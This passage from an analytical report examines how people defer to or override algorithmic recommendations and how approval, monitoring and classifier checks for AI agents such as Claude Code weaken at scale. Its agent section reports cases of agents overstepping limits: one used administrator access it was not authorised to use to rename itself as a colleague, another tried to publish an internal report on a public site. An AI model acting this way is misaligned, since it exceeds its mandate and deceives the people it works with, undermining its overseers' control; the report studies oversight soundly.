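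This design changes recommend mode to assist mode, and the learning matters to an organisation that wants its staff to remain able to catch errors. But that learning depends on what the explanation contains. "Household income exceeds the limit" leaves a grants caseworker nothing to conclude. The study also tested everyday food choices, made by people with no queue to clear and no supervisor.

### Explanations and confidence scores

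Companies often propose explaining the AI's recommendations as the remedy for unthinking acceptance, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports studies on three sets of tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

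Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether explanations reduce overreliance depends on how much work they save. In five studies with 731 people, most of whom used a simulated AI to solve mazes, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking easier than doing the task themselves. Paying them for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Both results agree with Aghion and Tirole's model.

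For the grants agency, "the applicant's income is too high" gives the caseworker a reason to agree, whereas "income of £31,400, from the payslip on page 4" shows the caseworker where to check. CORA's citations also show where to check, but a citation helps only if the reader can open the source and understand it quickly, and a medical paper is much harder to check than a maze.

Confidence scores address a different problem by showing reviewers which recommendations to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people trust it more when it deserved trust and less when it did not, but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. They suggest that people also need to know something the AI does not. A caseworker who sees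 "55% confident" but has only the same income figure as the software knows that the case is doubtful but has no better answer.

### Reasons for accepting, and choosing what to check

None of these experiments tests a rule requiring reasons for acceptance as well as rejection, which would remove the difference in IPIC that Privacy International criticised. At one minute each, giving reasons for all 9,800 acceptances in the northern office would take about 163 hours a year, and giving them for only the 1,990 accepted refusals would take 33. Either would take little time, but staff could paste in stock reasons. A question about a fact that varies between files, such as the income on the latest payslip, would be harder to answer without opening the file, but the payslip question would catch only errors that involve income.

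Even a reviewer who wants to check everything may not have a workable way to do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

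Participants preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded, based on what it was good and bad at, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which would keep reviewers motivated, but there is no reason to expect the AI's mistakes to be in those tests. They also wanted a clear description of their responsibilities, insight into how the AI decided, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other reviewers.

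The groups drew their ideal screens on paper, and the researchers turned the results into twelve design considerations. These are suggestions from twelve people, and the researchers did not measure whether the new screens would help reviewers catch more errors. The suggestions do point to a problem that the timings leave out. If a redesign makes every check slower, reviewers may work carefully for a week and then look for a faster way through, so an office would need to repeat its seeded cases months after the change.

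## When staff override, ignore or work around the system

Some staff resist software instead of deferring to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises early experiments showing that people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the human alternative, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite from six experiments, in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Because the laboratory evidence is mixed, studies of real workplaces are more useful, especially where researchers could compare the staff's decisions with the software's.

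### A hotline with wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. A high score means a child is likely to be taken into care or to be the subject of another report. If the score for being taken into care reached 18 for any child, the screen showed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

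The county later discovered that a fault had been giving the tool wrong inputs, mainly zeros where a database should have returned real counts. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have displayed. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores for real reports of abuse would have been unethical, so the fault offered a rare chance to see how they respond. The study covers 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the tool's launch and 10,946 from the 17 months after it, excluding those the county must investigate by law.

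The workers did not ignore the tool. The share of reports they sent for investigation rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. The county can investigate only a limited number of cases, so a rise in one group tends to mean a fall in the other.

Workers did not follow the score blindly either. After the launch, the displayed score was too low in 53% of reports, though usually not by much. The odds that workers investigated these reports were about 1.7 times as high as for reports with the same true score and no error. The odds that the county then offered services to the family or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

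This does not mean that workers noticed the fault. The fault did not affect families at random, and those with understated scores were probably in more danger than even the correct score implied. But if workers had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have investigated these families less often than they did, so they must have used other information.

The fault also hid the flag in 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one. Workers investigated about the same share of these reports whether or not they saw the flag, so the flag alone cannot explain the rise to 77%. Most of the displayed scores were still fairly high, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may also have made workers pay more attention to families' records.

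The 41 reports that wrongly received a flag showed a hint of automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate them, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to anything. The numbers are too small to be sure, but deference is plausible where disagreeing meant asking a supervisor.

Fogliato and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed that the county would have investigated the same number of reports, choosing those with the highest displayed scores.

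| Share of reports investigated | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Child in a poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other reports | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points both before and after the launch, but would have been 15 points with the tool alone. The gap between neighbourhoods narrowed from 5 points to 1, though this could be due to chance. It would have been 11 points with the tool alone. Workers narrowed the gaps by considering things that the score left out, and did not override the tool more for one group than another.

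Because the study cannot show how many families in each group needed an investigation, a smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate. The "tool alone" column also uses the faulty scores, so a working tool might have produced different gaps.

The workers had some advantages that other reviewers lack. They heard the calls themselves and could look up the correct records, and many had done the job before the tool existed. Nobody has tested whether people hired since then would correct its mistakes as well. The study also does not show that the workers were better than a properly working tool at judging ordinary reports.

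### Swedish caseworkers and the algorithm's choices

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, made that comparison for the Swedish Public Employment Service. Its algorithm uses 26 items of information to predict whether an unemployed person will soon find work. It recommends that people with good prospects look for work on their own and that the others join a programme, such as job-search coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it, and they decide after a remote meeting.

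Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. On average, caseworkers departed from the system's recommendation in 13.5% of cases, many times the rate in Poland's job centres. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, so they are assigned almost at random and caseworkers see similar groups of people. Differences in results therefore mostly reflect the caseworkers' decisions.

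The service wants to give programmes to the people who need them most, but a programme also changes a person's chances of finding work. Rambjer therefore looked only at people whom caseworkers told to search independently. If two caseworkers tell the same share of jobseekers to search independently, the one whose group finds more work has chosen better, because that group includes fewer people who needed help.

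By this measure, the employment rate in the caseworkers' groups was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm would have achieved, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm itself was only 1.8 points better than random selection, and the caseworkers were about half a point better. The service's managers had also weakened the algorithm by adding cut-offs that favour people who have been unemployed for longer. This lowered the employment rate by about one point, almost as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

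The overrides do not seem to have increased employment overall. The average rate of overriding reduced the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points, compared with no overrides. Some of this could be because people on a programme have less time to look for work, but Rambjer attributes most of it to whom the caseworkers chose. At 12 months, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Programmes such as vocational training may take longer than that to increase employment.

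Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation of job-search coaching, and the reasons suggest that some overrides were sensible. In 1,164 cases, the jobseeker already had some work or was about to start a job, and this group's employment rate was 23.5 percentage points higher than random selection would have produced. In another 502 cases, caseworkers thought the person would find work without help, and the rate was 6.8 points higher. But in the 195 cases where they rejected the recommendation because the jobseeker had declined the coaching, the rate was 32 points lower.

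The algorithm would have sent another 448 people to coaching although they were ineligible because they sat on a company's board. They also did badly on their own, so these overrides count against the caseworkers even though they were applying the service's criteria. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the caseworkers, though it is hard to tell how much of the 1.3 points this explains.

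Caseworkers also narrowed the gap in programme assignments between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The algorithm recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, which Rambjer considers a bigger gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned programmes to 15.3% and 12.7%. Overriding the algorithm reduced employment among natives within six months and had no clear effect on immigrants. Caseworkers also assigned programmes to more men than women, whereas the algorithm had slightly favoured women.

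The Swedish and American results are compatible, since staff may be good at noticing when a score doesn't fit a particular case but still be worse than a formula at predicting ordinary cases. If so, an organisation would benefit from letting staff override scores for specific reasons they can check, such as a job offer, while being more cautious about overrides based on a general impression.

### Parole officers who ask for more supervision

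In the US state of Georgia, an algorithm gives each person on parole a risk score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels. Parole officers changed the recommended level for 26% of them. They raised it in 941 cases and lowered it in 1,254. (The paper's summary table gives these counts the other way round, but its breakdown by level and its averages fit only this order.)

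When officers supervised people more strictly than the algorithm recommended, those people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than people supervised as recommended. More lenient supervision made no significant difference to rearrests. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers use their discretion well, because they prevent some crime when they are stricter and save resources when they are more lenient.

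I find this less convincing than the hotline study. The officers chose whom to supervise more strictly, and those people had fewer previous drug arrests on average (1.26 against 1.89), although they had more convictions for violence. They may have been less likely to be arrested again anyway. According to the paper, officers were assigned to parolees at random, but that doesn't make the people they chose comparable to the rest. Powell also worked for the department that supplied the data.

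Even if stricter supervision did reduce arrests, this would not show that the officers chose the right people, because the supervision might have worked equally well for anyone with a borderline score. To test the officers' judgement, the department would have to give stricter supervision to some randomly chosen parolees with the same scores and see whether the parolees the officers chose benefited more.

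### Following the system when it agrees with you

A reviewer may follow or override the software depending on whether its answer matches what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from a human expert. People followed it more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The supposed source made no significant difference, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

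A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefit checks, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to the problem. The effect may therefore depend on how aware people are of it.

Fogliato and colleagues cite similar evidence from courts. In research on bail decisions in Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In a Maryland study, officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Judges became more lenient when the error made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

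In the Georgia parole data, officers imposed stricter supervision than recommended on about 13% of Black parolees and 9% of white parolees. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences in their offences, so it doesn't prove bias, but a department could investigate the gap using records it already has.

Selective adherence is hard to see in an overall override rate. Suppose a caseworker in the invented grants agency accepts every refusal the system recommends for applicants from one neighbourhood but carefully checks refusals for everyone else. Her override rate might look healthy, and most of her overrides might be right, but applicants from the first neighbourhood would have no effective review. An agency can find this by comparing override rates between groups of applicants for the same kind of recommendation.

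### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, but doctors usually prescribe the drugs anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

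Many of these overrides are reasonable, because many of the warnings are unimportant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission. A review found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75%. Some alerts appear because of a fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also appeared when a doctor from an outpatient clinic opened the patient's record.

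But dismissing alerts can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who see many false alarms may then miss the real ones. If 92 of every 100 alerts are unimportant, a doctor who dismisses only those 92 catches all eight that matter. A doctor who dismisses 92 without reading them has the same 92% override rate but misses about seven of the eight, and so provides almost no oversight despite having full control over the prescription.

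In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review of 44 studies, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, probably partly because the studies defined "inappropriate" differently. Only five of the studies looked at what happened to patients, so there is little evidence of how much harm inappropriate overrides do.

The reasons doctors select from a menu for overriding an alert reveal little. "Will monitor", among the most common in the review, does not show whether the doctor read the alert. Comparing override rates between kinds of patient can be more informative. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 60% when the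 patient had taken such a drug before and 4% otherwise. It was 30% for patients at greater genetic risk and 39% for those at lower risk.

This pattern suggests that clinicians were using information about the patient. A doctor who knows that someone has taken ibuprofen without trouble has a reason to discount the warning, though perhaps not a good enough one if the dose or the patient's health has changed. Some clinicians may instead have been renewing prescriptions without thinking.

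### What makes staff defer or resist

Much of the difference between doctors and caseworkers probably comes from whether they can see the software's mistakes. A doctor often knows at once that a warning is irrelevant, so every false alarm lowers their trust in the next warning. Caseworkers often get no such feedback. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists letting people adjust an algorithm's output as one remedy for aversion. This might keep staff using a good tool after they have seen it fail, but it also lets them make the tool's results worse, as the Swedish caseworkers did.

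The type of decision matters too. According to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), people are more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. Research cited in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found that people rely on algorithms more when the algorithms do better than people on average and when they have to decide quickly, though time pressure has no bearing on how good the algorithm is.

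Professional status makes resistance more likely. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. In the painkiller study, rheumatologists overrode 57% of alerts and emergency staff overrode 4%. Rheumatologists may know these drugs better, but they also have more patients who need them. Staff who override more often are not necessarily better at it. In Sweden, the caseworkers who beat the algorithm overrode it less often than the others, and had no more experience and no higher pay.

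Responsibility can lead staff to follow a system or to override it. Polish clerks left profiles unchanged because they feared having to defend a change, whereas a doctor answers for the prescription whatever the software recommends and can dismiss an alert in a moment. Staff may also resist because they believe the decision belongs to somebody else. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts, and some wrote that the matter was for another physician. If that physician never sees the alert, nobody has considered the recommendation, although the record shows that a human overrode it.

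## When the system can act: approvals and permissions for AI agents

An AI agent can carry out actions, whereas a doctor who dismisses a drug warning still writes the prescription herself. Whoever deploys an agent must therefore also decide what it may do and when it must stop and ask for approval.

### Mandate, access and approval

The invented customer-service agent is allowed to draft refunds but not to pay them. That rule is its mandate, the formal authority written down for it. Its technical access is whatever its login allows, which might include paying refunds. An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects the action it proposes. A setting that approves actions in advance removes the pause for some or all of them. If the login can pay refunds and a setting lets payments through without a prompt, only the mandate stops the agent from paying them, and it works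 only as far as the agent follows its instructions.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in a simulated software company. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, which let it change user accounts, although its task did not authorise this. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

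People also have logins that let them do more than they are authorised to do, and usually little goes wrong. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that human judgement has made up for the difference and that agents remove that judgement. In one of his examples, a treasurer needs a department head's consent for payments above $500. A treasurer who knows the rule will ask for consent even if the payment software has no such limit, but an agent may pay the invoice without asking.

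Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

### From single actions to whole classes

Approving every action is tedious, so people tend to loosen the arrangement in stages. For the refund agent, they might look like this.

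| Stage | What the supervisor does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Confirms every refund | Recommend |
| Approval of a class | Allows all refunds under £50 once, then confirms only the larger ones | Automate below £50, recommend above |
| Monitoring | Reads a daily list of refunds and can reverse them or stop the agent | Automate, with a monitor |
| Monitoring by software | Sees only what a second program has blocked | Automate, with software as the monitor |

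Each move is reasonable on the evidence the supervisor has, but the move to the second stage can make the records misleading. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a month, 900 of them under £50, and the supervisor rejects 20 small ones and 10 large ones, an override rate of 3%. Once small refunds need no approval, she rejects 10 out of 100. Her override rate rises to 10%, even though she now decides only a tenth of the cases and the 20 small refunds she would have rejected are paid every month.

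Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the same progression on a large scale. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) came out in March, the agent by default asked the user before writing any file or running any command. By June, Anthropic reports, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Some rules were nearly unlimited, such as permission to run any Python program, which in practice lets the agent run anything. Anthropic gives 43% for rules of this kind, but it is unclear from its wording whether that is a share of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

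Users who still get prompts approve 97% of them. The remaining 3% overstates how often people stop the agent, because commands approved in advance never produce a prompt. When the agent presents a plan for approval before starting work, however, users reject 39% of the plans, though some of those rejections may only be requests for small changes. Still, the two figures suggest that many users have kept their authority over what the agent sets out to do but given up most of it over the individual steps. That is sensible for routine steps, but not when a single step can delete a database.

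### What monitoring catches

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in when needed.

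That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is small compared with the rise in freedom. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the result as users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study compares users with different amounts of experience, so part of the pattern may come from who keeps using the product and how hard their tasks are.

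Humans are involved in a smaller share of agents' actions on more complex tasks. Among actions that other companies' agents carried out through Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the study used Claude to classify the actions, and when researchers checked its classifications, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

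Monitoring works only if the monitor notices a problem. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by systems of several agents to find where each error entered. The typical error came about a fifth of the way through the run, and the typical gap before a visible symptom was two thirds of the run, so a person who steps in when something looks wrong would often be late. Restoring the agent's own state from before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. A language model did the annotation, and because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents go wrong.

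Some errors produce no symptom during the work. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most of the hidden defects, often while feeling confident. Regular use of AI agents did not help, but programming skill did: advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Although these groups had only seven and six people, the result is a reason not to treat long experience with an agent as a qualification for overseeing it. In interviews before the experiment, one user described checking the system's work at first, then letting it work on its own after it had done well.

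### Software in the reviewer's place

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and sorts it as acceptable or risky. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

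To justify the change, Anthropic cites what is effectively a seeded-case test. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The overlap between the testers' rejections and the classifier's blocks can be calculated from the published counts.

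| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Putting these testers behind the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because they missed nearly everything the classifier missed. Testers also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest measurement so far of an approval step becoming less effective with repetition. Most users also see a long stream of harmless prompts.

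There are reasons to discount this result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a week's work. The announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic also sells the product, and says that auto-mode users at companies complete about 25% more code changes.

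Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The people who chose each mode may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

The classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This review is more likely to work if the person sees three prompts a day instead of three hundred.

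Auto mode narrows the gap between formal and actual authority in an unusual way, by openly giving software a power that most users were not using. Companies had practical reasons to accept this. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) points out that checking every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last hours or run in parallel. One customer, Gusto, adopted the mode because tired engineers were turning the checks off.

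### When output grows faster than review

A person can also review the finished work instead of the steps. Programmers submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it. Pull requests leave a record of these reviews, so software companies offer the best evidence of what happens to review when agents multiply the amount of work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level in the tenth month. In stricter comparisons, which remove changes affecting everyone in the company, the increase attributed to AI is about 1.5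 times. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The Aghion and Tirole model predicts that this kind of overload will shift control away from the reviewer.

Colleagues reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume roughly shows where the extra work went.

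| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A colleague commented | 39 | 65 |
| A colleague approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No colleague reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, so they had not become lazier. Most of the additional changes were approved without comment or received no human review beyond the author's own. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the shift was partly policy and partly reviewers failing to keep up.

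Merge rates and the share of changes later reversed both stayed roughly flat. The lost reviews may not have been catching much, automated review may have caught the same mistakes, or some defects may take longer than a few months to surface. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also describe the company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, as an upper bound for the productivity gain.

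Other studies find little review in public projects, though they disagree about whether AI is the cause. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which covers only open-source software, reports that 79% of merged changes written by people with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. It also found that contributors with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than core members. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects had no recorded review, although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record.

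*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, AI-written changes were usually reviewed less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that it comes more from the people who use AI heavily, or the projects they work on, than from reviewers treating AI code differently. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of change.

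The main evidence on the other side comes from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), in which pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans. The paper's explanation is that reviewers engage more with agents' work. But agents wrote 72% of the review comments in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, so a comment count is weak evidence of human attention unless it separates human comments from agents' comments.

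### Measuring who leads the work

By June 2026, human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September the company published its R&D Automation Index, a broader measure that tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". By this measure, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" corresponds to a level that Anthropic labels AL4, at which humans still supervise the work. In the work counted by the index, people therefore keep formal authority while Claude directs much of what happens.

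Few organisations publish anything like this, and sorting work by who actually directs it is more informative than quoting a policy. The weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the company's study of agent autonomy, Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, and the same error here would make the 26% figure too low. If the models instead overstated their own role, the figure would be too high. Having outsiders rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' answers would show which way the ratings are off, if at all.

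METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's earlier attempt to assess its own research automation. It found that a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. The index is a different instrument, but it shares the problem that Anthropic is measuring itself.

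OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

These numbers cannot be used to rank the two companies, because a project could count as led by Claude in one system and as needing intervention in the other, and OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that succeeded. An intervention rate is also as hard to interpret as an override rate. A related question about the 26% is how often supervisors have changed the direction of the work that Claude leads. If they rarely do, someone would still need to test whether they would notice a bad direction.

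### Whoever sets the permissions

If nobody approves individual actions, the important choices are made earlier, when somebody sets the agent's goal and decides what it may access. Shariff argues that agents shift power to whoever controls those two things, rather than removing it from organisations. He is an independent researcher and says he has not yet tested his proposed method for measuring the gap between documented and practised authority. His argument is still easy to check against Claude Code, where several parties share control.

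| Who | What they can set |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The default mode, what the classifier blocks, and which of the user's own rules it ignores |
| The customer's administrator | One mode for everybody, a ban on auto mode, and extra actions that the agent may never take |
| The user | The mode, where the administrator allows a choice, and rules for particular commands |

Anthropic's change to the default in August removed the approval step from new sessions for every user on the affected plans who had not chosen a mode. No customer had to edit a policy. Garner Health, a healthcare company, applied auto mode to all 550 employees through one central setting. Each decision affected far more actions than any reviewer will see.

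Setting limits on an AI agent is different from deciding individual cases. An administrator who allows refunds under £50 doesn't choose who gets one, and she cannot foresee every action she has permitted, because nobody can fully predict how a language model will respond to context. Her settings determine which actions are possible, and within those bounds the model and whoever wrote its instructions largely determine what happens in each case. To see who has actual authority, it still helps to ask what would change the outcomes. Replacing the supervisor who skims the daily list might change nothing, whereas lowering the limit from £50 to £5 would change hundreds of cases overnight.

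*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes making these choices explicit in a specification that designers write before an agent application runs. It lists the agents, tools and data, the actions allowed, and the points where a person must approve. Separate software enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the agent's own compliance. A prototype of some of the core mechanisms shows that organisations could build such a system, but not that it would contain an agent in daily use. This approach also gives a lot of power to whoever can edit the specification.

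One New Zealand's rule that every agent has a named owner helps only if the owner knows the agent's settings and can change them. For the refund agent, an inventory entry would need to state the mandate, everything the login permits, which actions need a prompt, who can change each of these, and when someone last did. The company can also compare the mandate with the login's permissions by asking the agent, in a copy of the company's systems, to pay a refund and checking whether anything besides the agent's instructions stops the payment.

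## When the law treats a recommendation as the decision

A company that lets an agent pay refunds without asking a person to approve them has plainly automated those payments. Legal disputes more often concern recommend mode, in which the organisation argues that a person formally decides, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

The main EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

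These duties disappear when a member of staff takes a real part in the decision. A lender can therefore save a lot of work by declaring that its software only recommends, and having an officer click on each case takes little effort. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a ban on "solely" automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a superficial human step. An outsider who sees only the declared procedure cannot tell that the step is superficial. Public registers mostly repeat what organisations declare, and the ICO relied largely on the Home Office's own account when it accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool.

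### A score that counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with part of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

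The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. They found the effect significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

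Any loan officer at the bank took no part in calculating the score, so the officer's involvement could not help SCHUFA. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how the score works.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. They did not measure that behaviour or say what percentage of refusals would be enough. They also stressed that three parties were involved. An agency that calculates and uses its own score could argue that no gap arises, because it can explain the score itself. But the judges' broad reading of "decision" does not obviously depend on the number of parties.

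### Token review and the Uber drivers

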